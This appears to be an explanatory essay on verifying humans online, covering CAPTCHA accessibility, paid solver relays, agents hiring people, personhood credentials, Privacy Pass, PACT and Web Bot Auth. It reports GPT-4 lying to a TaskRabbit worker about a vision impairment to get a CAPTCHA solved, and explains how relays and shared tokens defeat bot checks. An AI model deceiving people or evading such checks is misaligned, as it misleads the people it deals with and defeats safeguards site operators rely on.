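For people who use screen readers, picture puzzles are a bigger obstacle than clicks. A screen reader can describe a picture only if the page supplies a written description. *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), from the web standards body W3C, points out that describing a CAPTCHA would defeat its purpose, since programs could read the description too. W3C therefore lets sites leave the answer out of the description if they offer another version of the test that uses a different sense.

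The other version is usually a recording of spoken digits or words, distorted and mixed with noise to defeat speech-recognition software. A listener who misses a digit has to replay the recording, whereas a picture stays on the screen. The listener also may not know whether to type "7" or "seven". People who are both deaf and blind can use neither version. *Moravec's Paradox* (2025), a paper on hearing tests for AI, cites a study in which blind users solved a popular audio puzzle about 46% of the time. In a larger study of several types of audio puzzle, 89 blind participants succeeded 43% of the time.

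Machines can now do better than people on at least one audio CAPTCHA. *Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models* (Ding, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven audio CAPTCHAs on five AI systems and 63 people, 36 of them visually impaired. It reports that people solved Google's version at the first attempt only 23% of the time, but that figure counts only whichever of three listeners needed the most attempts at each recording. If the listeners were equally able and independent, each succeeded at the first attempt about 62% of the time (0.616³ ≈ 0.233). The AI systems solved 70% to 97% of the same recordings, so a site that refused everyone who failed would turn away a larger share of people than of machines.

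If a site offers two versions of a test, an attacker can choose the easier one. W3C reports that Google's service had begun refusing to provide the audio version even while offering it on the screen. This may stop some programs, but it leaves a blind visitor with only the picture.

### What other visitors go through

Sighted people also fail these tests fairly often. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues had 1,400 people solve 14,000 puzzles of the kinds used on popular websites, and compared their results with those of attacks that other researchers had published.

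| Puzzle | Time, people | Accuracy, people | Time, program | Accuracy, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15 seconds | 50–84% | Under 1 second | 99.8% |
| Google's image puzzle | 15–26 seconds | 81% | 17.5 seconds | 85% |
| hCaptcha's image puzzle | 18–32 seconds | 71–81% | 14.9 seconds | 98% |

For distorted text, the human figure measures how often people agreed on what the text was. Ignoring capitalization raises it to 73–93%. The programs in the table are also older than today's general-purpose models.

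Google's checkbox provides a rare measurement of how often a background test fails to clear people. It let 85% of participants through with a click on its easiest setting and 71% on its strictest. The remaining 15% to 29% had to solve an image puzzle because the background signals alone didn't clear them. In the sign-up example, by comparison, 2% of people were flagged. The participants were workers on Mechanical Turk, where later surveys found many suspicious responses, so some participants may have had automated help. Searles and colleagues considered this unlikely, partly because each participant had to solve ten puzzles.

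The time people took to solve a puzzle rose by an average of 0.09 seconds per year of age, so a 70-year-old took about 4.5 seconds longer than a 20-year-old on average. That hardly matters for one puzzle, but strict time limits meant to stop slow models would reject older people more often than younger ones.

Some people leave without finishing. In a follow-up experiment, 174 of 574 paid participants quit early, though not all of them because of a puzzle. Participants were more likely to quit when the puzzles were part of creating an account. A website may not count people who give up as errors, so its measured false rejection rate can be too low. *Dazed & Confused* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023) followed more than 3,600 users of a university's live account service for 13 months and concluded that websites should abandon reCAPTCHA v2, the checkbox and image test.

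### Unusual movements and shared addresses

Tests that run in the background spare people the puzzle, but they compare each visitor with a typical person at a typical computer. Paul, Hossen and Hei (2026) warn in *ThermoCAPTCHA* that such tests may discriminate against people with motor impairments. A person with a tremor may move the pointer in ways that few others do, and someone who dictates can enter a whole sentence at once, which may look like pasting. Studies of agent detection provide little evidence of how often this happens. For example, Fayolle and colleagues made the human visits in their study themselves, and Wang and colleagues' participants were students.

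A visitor's connection can cause the same problem. Cloudflare describes how a site might block an internet address that makes ten times as many requests as others. If the address belongs to a VPN, a service that routes many customers' traffic through shared addresses, the requests may come from many ordinary people. The site can raise the limit, say from 10 requests a second to 100, but an attacker on the same VPN can then also send up to 100. If several hundred people share the address, the new limit may still be too low. Some people who run into such limits don't know they share an address.

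### Writers whom detectors mistake for AI

Text detectors can also mistake people's writing for AI output. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors labelled more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated, but classified essays by American eighth-graders almost perfectly. The detectors flagged far fewer of the non-native speakers' essays after ChatGPT rewrote them with richer vocabulary.

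The two groups of essays differed in more than the writers' first language, so *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared academic papers by non-native writers with professionally edited versions of the same papers. The papers came from Wordvice, an editing company where one of the researchers works. On unedited papers from before ChatGPT, the share that a detector wrongly flagged ranged from 0% to 100%.

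| Detector | Human-written papers flagged as AI |
|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% |
| MAGE | 16.7% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% |

Editing made MAGE flag fewer papers and Fast-DetectGPT flag more, although people had written both versions. A writer cannot avoid suspicion just by improving their English, because the effect depends on which detector the reader uses. These results don't show how much of the error is specific to non-native writers, since there was no comparison group of native writers. They also don't show that Binoculars is the best detector, since a detector that called everything human would also score 0%.

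Differences between groups can be much smaller. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% from general forums. The rates were 1.7% and 1.2% when every post was cut to 300 words. The forums are only a rough guide to who is autistic, and the detector is too old for its results to tell us much about current ones. But a site that can reject no more than 1 in 2,000 real people could not use it for either group.

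### Why sparing unusual people lets more agents through

Because people vary, whoever sets a test's threshold has to choose between missing agents and rejecting people. Suppose agents score 0 on average and most people average 4, but an unusual 5% of people average only 1. Each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold that catches 90% of agents then rejects 0.3% of typical people and 61% of unusual ones. Out of 10,000 people, it rejects 336, including 305 of the 500 unusual ones.

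The test rejects most people in one group, even though its overall false rejection rate is only 3.4%. A study with 40 human participants would include about two people from that group and could easily miss the problem. If the site lowers the threshold until it rejects only 10% of that group, it catches only 39% of agents. The site could use a more lenient threshold for that group alone, but it would have to know who belongs to it, and an agent can claim to be a member.

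*When Being Wrong Is Right* (Bao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents a new kind of audio puzzle that uses sounds most people mishear and counts the common mistake as the correct answer. In one puzzle, visitors count sounds, and the accepted answer is the number most people hear, which is lower than the number in the recording. In the other, they classify sounds. A model that analyses the recording accurately should fail both.

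| Test | People who pass | Best AI attack |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying sounds | 78% | 19% |
| Counting sounds | 90% | 17% |
| Both | 76% | 3% |

Requiring both puzzles stops most of the remaining machines and seems to exclude few extra people. But five of the 50 participants failed the counting puzzle and, judging from the figures, four of those five also failed the other one. If the failures had been independent, only about one person would have failed both. So a person who fails one such test is likely to fail the next.

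Bao and colleagues acknowledge that people with unusual hearing may give the physically correct answer, which the test would reject. Their participants were all adult native English speakers, so the pass rate may be lower among the general public. The attackers in the study also did not train a model on the puzzles, though training might have taught it to make the same mistakes people do.

### Hiring a person to pass the test

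In a relay, a machine that cannot pass a test forwards it to a hired person, who solves it and sends back the result. Companies have sold this service for more than a decade, and Paul and colleagues give current prices of $1 to $4 per thousand puzzles.

The attacker's program sends the service the address of the protected page and the code that identifies the site to the CAPTCHA provider. A worker opens the puzzle in their own browser and solves it, and the provider issues a token, a code confirming that the visitor passed. The worker's software sends the token back, and the program attaches it to its own form before it expires. A reCAPTCHA token expires after about two minutes.

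Better puzzles don't stop a service from using human workers to solve them. People took 31 seconds on average to solve one of Liu and colleagues' puzzles, so a worker would need nearly nine hours to solve a thousand. Even if the service charged ten times its current top price for the extra work, each solution would cost 4 cents, compared with roughly 40 cents for the cheapest successful AI attack on those puzzles.

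Paul and colleagues propose tying each token to the browser session and device that asked for it, so that a token from the worker's computer would not work on the attacker's. Their system also checks that someone is there by taking a picture with a heat-sensitive camera. It recognised people with 96.7% accuracy, but few visitors own such a camera. The visitor's computer adds the time and signature to the picture, so an attacker who controls that computer could probably sign an old picture again.

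Tying tokens to a device stops the simplest relays, but the attacker can let the worker control the agent's own browser remotely. The session and device then match, and a human makes the clicks. Total variation distance doesn't help here because the verifier is comparing one person's behaviour with another's. Behaviour can therefore show at most that a person took part, not whether that person wanted the account or who used the site afterwards.

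A site can still make relays more expensive by checking behaviour throughout a visit. For a 20-minute survey, an attacker would then have to pay a worker for the full 20 minutes instead of the few seconds it takes to tick a checkbox.

### Agents as employers

The best-known example of an AI system using a person this way comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. In a safety test, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model answered that it had a vision impairment. The excuse was plausible because blind people do need help with these puzzles. Researchers carried out some of the steps, so the test is weak evidence of what the model could have done alone.

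RentAHuman, a marketplace built for AI agents, opened in February 2026 and lets software post paid tasks for people. Later that month, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected 303 of its task listings for *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*. Of these, 99 (32.7%) came through software connections rather than the ordinary website. A person can use the same connections, so this doesn't prove that an agent decided to post the tasks, but some patterns suggest automation. For example, one account posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart.

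The median payment was $25 per worker. Some listings offered $12 to $15 for opening Google accounts, and one campaign offered $1 each to up to 500 people for following a social media account. Mehta and Deshkumar compare the marketplace to CAPTCHA-solving services, except that its workers can do almost anything. Paid followers pass tests for automated behaviour because they are people using their own accounts. Workers had filled at most a few per cent of the advertised places, so the listings are better evidence of what someone wanted to buy than of what they got.

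The workers may not know who hired them. The platform described the poster as "human" in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that came through software. A person may also be directing the AI that hires them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that, under agency law, both the AI system and the person using it might count as agents who delegate tasks. If someone tells an AI agent to promote a product and it hires followers, a social platform that sees only the followers will correctly conclude that they are human.

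### What a ticket seller needs to know

Suppose a music fan asks an agent to buy two tickets the moment they go on sale. The seller needs to know that the payment is valid and that the card's owner agreed to it. It may also limit each customer to four tickets, to leave some for others. The seller can't check any of these things by finding out whether a person or a program clicked the button. A reseller who hires people to buy tickets would pass a perfect human-machine test, while the fan's agent would fail it.

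Speed is a better reason to care about agents. If they buy every seat in the first second, people who buy by hand have no chance. The seller could hold a lottery among everyone who registers during the first hour, so speed would no longer matter. A reseller would then try to register hundreds of times, and the seller would need to know whether each entry came from a different person.

Cloudflare's April 2026 case for moving past bots and humans, which also used a ticket-buying assistant as an example, runs roughly as follows:

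1. A server sees a request but usually cannot know what happens to its reply. One person may read the page, or a program may store it.
2. "Human detection" actually recognises how people have traditionally used keyboards, screens and browsers. Those habits are changing.
3. A site's practical problems come from what visitors do. A server that can handle 100 requests a second and receives 200 must turn some away, whether or not people sent them.
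4. Some bots are welcome, such as a crawler that brings a site enough readers to justify its load, and some people are not.
5. A site should therefore pay more attention to intent and behaviour than to whether the visitor is human.

Cloudflare still calls the ability to detect automation critical, so the conclusion is about priorities. The company also sells bot management and is helping to develop the anonymous tokens it recommends as part of the answer.

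The argument is strong for load but weaker for intent, because a server cannot directly observe a visitor's intent any more than it can observe whether the visitor is human. A thousand requests for concert pages might come from fans' assistants or from a reseller checking prices. Judging visitors by conduct also requires consequences for bad conduct, but Cloudflare acknowledges that on an open, anonymous web, a blocked visitor can return with a new account and a clean record. To make consequences last, a site must be able to recognise the same visitor again, or at least make new accounts hard to get.

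### When good conduct is not enough

Some services only serve their purpose if the participants are people. An agent can vote once in a poll, follow every rule and put no strain on the server, but it has no opinion of its own to add to the count. Someone on a dating site hopes to meet the person in the photographs, so even a courteous program is a deception. If a thousand agents each posted one polite, relevant comment supporting the same view in a public debate, readers would overestimate how many people hold it.

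These sites could forbid agents, and a defender of Cloudflare's position could then count taking part as an agent as bad conduct. But a site can enforce that rule only by finding out which visitors are agents, so it still needs a human-machine test.

Even a site running a poll or survey may not need a person to do the clicking. Someone who cannot use a mouse might tell an agent which candidate to choose or what answers to give. A ban on agents would exclude that person, even though the opinions are their own. The site needs to know who formed the opinion, and neither a fingerprint nor a pointer movement can show that.

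Common uses of the web therefore need different things from a test.

| Use | Must a person take part? | Only once per person? | Conduct that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a public article | No | No | Not overloading the site |
| Buying shoes | No | No | Paying |
| Buying tickets with a limit per customer | No | Yes | Paying, respecting resale rules |
| Opening a free email account | Not necessarily | Roughly, to prevent bulk sign-ups | Not sending spam |
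| Answering a paid survey | Yes | Yes | Answering carefully |
| Voting in a poll | Yes, to make the choice | Yes | Not selling the vote |
| Using a dating site | Yes | Usually | Being honest and respectful |
| Joining a public debate | Yes, if readers take comments as people's views | Yes, for the same reason | Not abusing others |

The table leaves out services such as online banking, which must check that the visitor is the account's owner or someone the owner has authorised.

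Behaviour during a visit can show that someone is overloading a server, but it is almost no help in telling whether the same person has visited before. For example, someone with ten accounts can solve a puzzle by hand for each one, producing ten records of real human behaviour.

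## Credentials that vouch for a person

To stop one person from opening ten accounts, a site needs evidence beyond what it can observe during a visit. An organisation can check each person once and issue them a digital token to show elsewhere. One such token, a personhood credential, shows that the organisation once verified that its holder is a person, without revealing who they are.

The simplest kind of credential would offer little privacy. Suppose an office checks Ana's passport and gives her a signed certificate with the number 4711, which she uses on a dating site and a political forum. Both sites can verify the signature, but both also see the number. They can use it to connect her two accounts, and the office can tell them her name. Much of the technical work on credentials goes into removing these links.

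### The four roles in Privacy Pass

Privacy Pass is a system of anonymous tokens. Cloudflare handles billions of them a day, mostly for services that hide their users' internet addresses. According to Mozilla (2026), Privacy Pass began as a way to spare users of the anonymity network Tor from solving so many CAPTCHAs.

Davidson, Iyengar and Wood (2024), in *The Privacy Pass Architecture*, describe four roles. The client is the visitor's browser or other software, and the origin is the website, which is the verifier in a human-machine test. The attester checks something about the client, and the issuer makes the tokens. One company can play several of these roles. A visit goes like this:

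1. The browser requests a page, and the origin asks for a token from an issuer it trusts.
2. If the browser has already stored a suitable token, it skips to step 6.
3. Otherwise, the attester checks the client. It might set a CAPTCHA, examine the device or confirm that the user has a valid account somewhere.
4. The browser sends the issuer a request for a token, usually through the attester.
5. The issuer signs the request, and the browser turns the reply into a finished token.
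6. The browser sends the token to the origin, which checks the signature and makes sure that nobody has used the token before.

A token is only as reliable as the check in step 3. If the attester sets a puzzle that GPT-6 Astra solves three times out of four, an agent can collect tokens almost as easily as a person. Davidson and colleagues therefore describe tokens used this way as a low-quality signal against fraud.

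### How a blind signature hides the token

In step 5 the issuer has to sign a token without seeing it. It can do this with a blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum invented in the 1980s to make digital payments untraceable. In a paper version, Ana writes a random number on a slip and seals it in an envelope lined with carbon paper. The issuer signs the outside of the envelope, and the carbon copies the signature onto the slip. When Ana later shows the slip, the issuer can recognise its signature but has never seen the number.

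Denis, Jacobs and Wood (2023), in *RSA Blind Signatures*, set out a version that uses arithmetic with remainders. The issuer publishes two numbers, *n* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. All results are remainders after division by *n*. The issuer chooses *d* so that raising a number to the power *d* and then to the power *e* gives back the original number. Leaving out the formatting and safety checks, the steps are:

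- The browser picks a token number *m* and a random number *r*, and sends the issuer *m* × *r*ᵉ.
- The issuer raises this to the power *d*, which gives *m*ᵈ × *r*, and sends it back.
- The browser divides by *r*. This leaves *m*ᵈ, which is the issuer's signature on *m*.
- The origin later raises the signature to the power *e* and checks that the result is *m*.

For example, take *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7. The browser picks *m* = 5 and *r* = 2, computes 5 × 2³ = 40, and sends the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 7. The issuer computes 7⁷ and returns its remainder, 28. The browser divides 28 by 2 to get its signature, 14. The origin checks that 14³ = 2,744 leaves a remainder of 5, which equals *m*.

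The issuer saw only 7 and 28. It cannot recover the 5, because a browser with *m* = 2 and *r* = 26 would also have sent 7. With real keys, practically every token number has some *r* that would produce the same request, so the request contains no information about which token resulted. Real values of *n* have hundreds of digits, so nobody can work out *d*.

This guarantee covers only the token. If Ana collects a token at 10:02 and the origin receives one a second later from the same internet address, the two companies can still connect the two events. Storing tokens for later use and hiding the address both help. A dishonest issuer could also sign Ana's tokens with a key it uses for nobody else, so browsers need a way to check that everyone gets the same key.

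### One credential per person

An ordinary Privacy Pass token does not solve the problem of the ten accounts, because one person may be able to collect ten tokens. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, therefore set two requirements:

- **Credential limit:** an issuer gives each eligible person at most one credential.
- **Unlinkable pseudonymity:** the holder has a separate pseudonym at each service, and nobody can connect the pseudonyms, even if the services and the issuer pool their records.

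In a typical design, Ana's phone stores a secret number and combines it with a site's name to compute her pseudonym there. She might always be K7 on the forum and Q2 on the dating site. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the pseudonym belongs to a valid credential without revealing which one. If the forum bans K7, Ana cannot come back under another name, because her credential always produces K7 for that site.

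The limit of one account per person applies to each issuer separately. Someone who enrols with three issuers can open three accounts on a site that accepts all of them, so a ticket seller that allows four tickets per customer might sell that person twelve. The seller could accept only one issuer, but would lose customers who can't or won't enrol with it.

Adler and colleagues argue that AI systems cannot forge these credentials, because they cannot pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography. The first reason holds only if enrolment includes an offline step, such as a visit to an office. A selfie sent over the internet doesn't provide the same protection, and Adler and colleagues advise reconsidering how much to trust selfie checks now that AI can help fake them.

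### Who vouches for the person

Issuers can start from very different evidence about a person, which Adler and colleagues call the root of trust.

| Root of trust | What the issuer checks | Does it prevent a second enrolment? | Who may be left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government identity | An official record, such as a tax number | Usually, within one country | People without papers |
| Iris scan | The pattern of the eye | Yes, if the issuer compares it with earlier scans | People far from a scanner or unwilling to use one |
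| Device | That someone unlocked a phone or computer | No, since a person can own several | People with old or unusual devices |
| Existing account | A subscription or an account in good standing | Only as far as the site limits its own accounts | People with few accounts |

A government already keeps the records it needs to issue credentials. In one example from Adler and colleagues, a state offers a credential to everyone with a tax number but cannot trace its use afterwards. Such a system needs the privacy protections they require, because an ordinary identity check gives the person's name to whoever runs it.

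The best-known system based on iris scans is World ID, developed by Tools for Humanity, a company founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. People enrol by looking into the Orb, a device about the size of a soccer ball (Bateman and Pickles, 2026, *How Humans Take Back the Internet From AI Bots*). An iris scan doesn't depend on a government, but the search for duplicates becomes harder as membership grows. If the software mistook one person for another once in 10 billion comparisons, a newcomer to a system with 100 million members would have about a 1% chance of being turned away as a duplicate.

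In March 2024, Spain's data protection agency ordered the project to stop collecting iris data. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered the project to delete biometric data it had gathered in Kenya.

Device checks are the easiest to use. A passkey is a cryptographic key that the user unlocks with a fingerprint, a face or a code. When a phone checks a face, it does the comparison itself and sends the site only a confirmation that the key was unlocked. That confirmation doesn't show whether the same face has unlocked other accounts.

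A site can vouch to other sites for a user it already knows. Mozilla gives the example of a VPN provider with paying subscribers. Websites often block shared VPN addresses, but if the provider vouched for each customer, a site could set limits for each one. A subscription shows only that someone paid, not that a person is using the VPN.

### Reddit's checks

Reddit announced in March 2026 that it would ask some accounts to show that a person was behind them. According to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*, these checks would be rare and would apply to accounts with signs of automated posting. Reddit said it might restrict accounts that failed. It began by using passkeys and Apple's Face ID for the checks, and was considering World ID.

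Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods* quotes Reddit as saying a passkey shows that "a human probably did something". Reddit called this a great starting point. It said that government identity checks are its least preferred method and that some countries, including the UK and Australia, require them.

This check makes sense as a second stage after a test of behaviour, because a person wrongly flagged by the test loses a few seconds instead of an account. It does little against an operator with fifty accounts who is willing to touch a fingerprint sensor fifty times and then let the agents go on posting. Reddit also has no plans to stop people from using AI to write their posts, so a person can pass the check honestly and still post text written by a chatbot.

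### PACT

On 22 June 2026 Cloudflare announced Private Access Control Tokens, or PACT, a proposal it is developing with the browser makers Mozilla, Google and Microsoft and the shopping platform Shopify. The partners want to extend Privacy Pass so that many unrelated sites can vouch for their users.

Suppose Ana subscribes to a VPN. In Mozilla's account of the design, her VPN provider acts as an "Anchor" and gives her browser a batch of "Endorsements". When she first visits a news site, her browser exchanges one Endorsement for a "Credential" from the site's "Moderator". The Moderator, which may be the site itself, sets the limits. The Credential has a hidden balance. On each visit, the browser proves that the balance is high enough without revealing it, and the Moderator can raise or lower it based on her behavior. If she floods the site with requests, the Moderator can refuse to return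 an updated Credential.

The balance would fix a weakness in Privacy Pass that Cloudflare described in April. If an issuer gives a client 100 tokens and the client misbehaves after using one, no one can cancel only the other 99. A draft from the IRTF, a research group for internet technology, describes a method in which the client spends part of its credit and gets the rest back as anonymous credit.

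The Moderator learns that Ana's Endorsement came from one of the Anchors it trusts, but not which one, since that would reveal which services she uses. It therefore cannot give someone vouched for by a bank a higher starting balance than someone vouched for by a free email service, so it has to give everyone the balance suited to the weakest Anchor on its list. Mozilla suggests collecting encrypted statistics that would show which Anchors vouch for the most abuse without identifying any user.

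The partners describe PACT's purpose differently. Cloudflare says in its announcement that sites with strong knowledge of "personhood" would issue the tokens, and that a token would prove a human is in the loop. Mozilla argues that sites don't need such proof because the harm from bots comes from their scale, so it is enough to tie each visitor's limit to something an attacker cannot cheaply copy, such as a subscription or a phone number. A company that runs agents could act as an Anchor for them. If the partners build what Mozilla describes, PACT will limit each visitor's activity but won't establish whether the visitor is human.

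PACT is still a proposal. In June, The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* reported that the partners had announced no timeline, and Mozilla said draft specifications were still to come. At the end of July, *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026) reported that PACT had not launched.

The case for urgency may also be weaker than it looks. The Next Web links the project to Cloudflare's figure that bots make about 58% of web requests. But the personal blog rud.is cites an objection that this figure covers only requests for HTML pages, and that people account for about two-thirds of all traffic.

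### What a token proves

A valid token shows that an issuer signed it after an attester approved the client. If the attester met applicants in person, the site can conclude that a person enrolled at some point, but not that this person is acting now, wrote the words on the screen or agreed to the purchase.

Even the conclusion about enrolment depends on the reliability of every attester the issuer trusts. Suppose an issuer works with five attesters and attackers learn to fool one. The origin cannot tell which tokens came through that attester, so Davidson and colleagues conclude that it cannot trust any of the issuer's tokens until someone fixes the problem.

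A credential can reach someone else in several ways:

- **Lent.** Ana lets her brother use her credential to open a forum account. The forum has one account for one person, but Ana can no longer open her own. If the forum bans her brother, the ban applies to her too, so she has a reason to be careful about lending it.
- **Sold.** Ben has no interest in the forum and sells the use of his credential for $20. The buyer connects an agent to it. A ban costs Ben nothing he cares about, so the threat of one does not deter him.
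- **Stolen.** A malicious program copies the secret from Ana's phone, and the thief takes her place at services she hasn't joined. She may notice only when one of them turns her away. The issuer cannot see where the thief used the credential, because the system hides that from everyone. It also has to cancel the old credential when it issues a new one, or two will be in use.
- **Handed to an agent.** Ana asks an assistant to buy concert tickets and lets it use her credential. Mozilla expects agents to carry their users' Credentials in this way, with the user remaining accountable for what the agent does. That may be enough for the ticket seller. A survey firm would still not know who composed the answers.

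The site receives the same valid proof in all these cases. It could require a fingerprint or face check at every use, with the secret locked inside a chip so that nobody can copy it. This would make theft and bulk sales harder, but Ana could still unlock her phone for an agent, and Ben could still unlock his for a buyer.

Single-use tokens are easier to pass on, since nothing ties them to the client that obtained them. Davidson and colleagues describe a "hoarding attack" in which many clients collect tokens and give them to one client to spend. An issuer can limit how many tokens each client receives. If it also runs the site that accepts the tokens, it can compare where clients obtain them with where they spend them. For example, it would look suspicious if thousands of tokens issued to home connections were spent from one data centre.

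rud.is predicts that tokens accepted across the web will lead to token farms and to brokers who sell "personhood". The post gives no examples of actual sales, but the existing trade in CAPTCHA solutions makes the prediction plausible.

### Why a cap still limits mass abuse

A hired worker can solve a thousand puzzles but has only one credential from each issuer. At the prices Paul and colleagues found, solving the puzzles for 1,000 accounts costs between $1 and $4. If a site allows one account per credential and accepts one issuer, the attacker needs the credentials of 1,000 different people, which would cost $20,000 at Ben's invented price of $20 each.

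Credentials also make bans more expensive for the attacker. When a site bans a pseudonym, the credential behind it no longer works there, and the attacker has to find another person willing to sell one. An account opened by solving a puzzle is easier to replace, because the same worker can solve another puzzle.

An attacker can spread the cost by using each credential at many services:

cost per account = price of a credential / number of accounts it opens.

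If Ben's credential opens one account at each of 50 services, each account costs 40 cents. The one-account limit still holds at each service, but it may not make the accounts too expensive for someone who can use all 50.

A cap also does little against abuse that needs only a few accounts. By Westwood's figures, changing a poll's leader takes up to 52 false responses, and credentials for all 52 would cost only $1,040 at $20 each. The cap doesn't limit activity within an account either, so a site that wants to stop one person's agent from posting a thousand comments a day also needs a limit on comments.

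### Two trilemmas

Each of these systems relies on a trusted organisation, and two arguments suggest that it would be hard to do without one. Both are trilemmas, in which three desirable things cannot all be had together.

Mukherjee, Ravi and colleagues (2023) call theirs the "Ghost Trilemma". They argue that a fully decentralised system, with no trusted authority, cannot verify three things about a user at once:

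- **sentience**, meaning that the user is a real human
- **location**, meaning that the user is where they claim to be
- **uniqueness**, meaning that the user is not sharing or faking credentials.

The first two conflict because of timing. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a device that replies within 2 milliseconds must be less than 200 kilometres away. A person needs seconds to read and answer a question, which is long enough to send the question to the other side of the world and back. A computer in Paris could therefore pass the timing test while a person on another continent answers the questions.

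Uniqueness is hard to ensure because someone, normally a central authority, has to notice when a newcomer has already enrolled. One alternative is to tie a credential to digital money that anyone who borrows the credential could take. This would discourage sharing, but all the participants would then need to agree on who owns what.

Mukherjee and colleagues only sketch a proof of their trilemma, and they say a full proof may be difficult because the problem involves human beings. The trilemma is better read as an explanation of why earlier systems struggled than as a theorem. Personhood credentials avoid it by relying on trusted issuers and not trying to verify location.

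In April 2026, Cloudflare described a trilemma for sites dealing with bad behaviour. It argued that a system for controlling access can have only two of three properties: decentralisation, anonymity and accountability.

| Properties | Example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised and anonymous | The open web today | A blocked visitor can return with a new account |
| Decentralised and accountable | Logging in to a site through an account held elsewhere | The other company learns which sites the user visits |
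| Anonymous and accountable | No widely used system | It would probably need a body to make and enforce rules |

Cloudflare offers no proof of this either, and is working on a way around it. PACT would be decentralised if many Anchors and Moderators took part, anonymous because of its cryptography, and accountable because bad behaviour lowers a Credential's balance. But the accountability is limited, because a person who loses one Credential can get another with a spare Endorsement. The penalty therefore depends on how scarce Endorsements are.

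### Exclusion, surveillance and gatekeepers

Some people will not have a credential, and a site that requires one will turn them away. If 3% of people cannot get one, that is worse than the test in the sign-up example that wrongly flagged 2%. Every site with that rule would also turn away the same people. Those at risk include users of Tor, old hardware and less common browsers, according to rud.is.

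Mozilla replies that people without an Endorsement could still solve a CAPTCHA or create an account, as they do today. Davidson and colleagues similarly recommend that issuers accept several kinds of check, but they acknowledge that if an attacker can choose between a device check and a CAPTCHA, the token provides no more assurance than whichever is easier to pass.

The fallback may also get worse over time. rud.is describes a "ratchet effect", in which tokens begin as a convenience and end up as a requirement that nobody decided on. Suppose a site has 9,000 human visitors and 1,000 bots, and no bot has a token. If 10% of the people have tokens, bots make up about 11% of the visitors without one. If 95% of the people have tokens, bots make up 69% of those without. The site then has good reason to suspect every visitor without a token, although the 450 people among them have done nothing differently.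 A rule that sites must never penalise a missing token would prevent this, but sites would then have to ignore useful evidence.

Tokens could also enable surveillance. Even if no one can trace a token, a site could learn a lot about visitors by asking which issuers' tokens they hold. With ten issuers there are 1,024 possible combinations, and a rare one could identify someone. PACT is designed to prevent this by hiding which Anchor was involved and allowing each site only one Moderator.

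Cloudflare concedes the broader danger that a system built to prove one fact can later be used to prove others. A site might first request proof that a visitor has solved a puzzle, then later request proof that the visitor has an Apple or Google account. Cloudflare replies that the alternatives are worse, because sites already demand logins and collect browser fingerprints, often without the visitor's knowledge. When a site makes an explicit request, the browser can at least show the visitor what information is being requested.

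Pickles, chief policy officer at Tools for Humanity, argues in the interview with Bateman that a service should receive only the answer it needs, such as whether someone is over 18, and not a date of birth. The principle is good, but it doesn't limit how many such questions a service asks. The company also has to persuade people to let it scan their eyes before it can offer them this privacy.

The hardest objection to answer is about who decides which issuers to accept. In 2023 Google abandoned a proposal called Web Environment Integrity, which would have let sites check a visitor's browser, operating system and device. Mozilla says the proposal could have made it virtually impossible to build a new browser. The site rud.is argues that PACT would create the same concentration of power in a different way, because a few large companies already have the accounts needed to vouch for most people.

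Mozilla says each site would choose its Moderator and each Moderator would choose its Anchors, so no single company could shut out a newcomer. That protects the right to choose, but many site owners may accept whatever list their security provider supplies. Under the stricter test Cloudflare proposes, anyone, anywhere, should be able to build their own device and browser and still get access to the web. Cloudflare says the project should stop if checks by device makers become the only workable signal.

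This test could conflict with efforts to stop token farming, because the obvious way to stop it is to issue tokens only to approved hardware, which would give control back to the hardware's manufacturers. The partners have not yet published rules for choosing issuers or for appeals by people an issuer refuses, so nobody can tell how they would settle the conflict.

A personhood credential also doesn't help a program that isn't acting for a particular person, such as the Internet Archive's crawler, which saves copies of web pages, or the programs security researchers use to scan the internet for weaknesses. rud.is warns that sites could start to suspect such programs because they have no token. But their operators have little need for anonymity and could identify themselves to sites.

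## Ways for agents to identify themselves

An agent's operator can try to prove to a website that the agent is a machine. This is easier than proving that a visitor is a person, because machines can do things that no unaided person can, such as signing every request with a secret key or reading a long page in a second. But only operators who want sites to recognise their agents will offer such proof.

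### Web Bot Auth

Operators have long identified their crawlers by a name in a request header or by a published list of internet addresses. But anyone can copy the name, and a cloud company may rent the same address to one customer after another. Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard, uses cryptographic signatures instead. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google, describes the September version.

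The operator first creates a private key and a matching public key. Only the private key can produce signatures that the public key confirms. A visit then works like this:

1. The operator publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
2. For each request, the agent's software signs a short text that names the site it is visiting, the address of the public key and the time when the signature expires.
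3. The software sends the signature with the request, in three extra headers.
4. The site fetches the public key, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature.

In April, Cloudflare named OpenAI, Google, Amazon's cloud service AWS and itself among the companies that sign requests from their platforms. It said some large operators accept being identifiable in return for reliable access. Others avoid being identifiable because they expect sites to block them, or because they act for users who want privacy.

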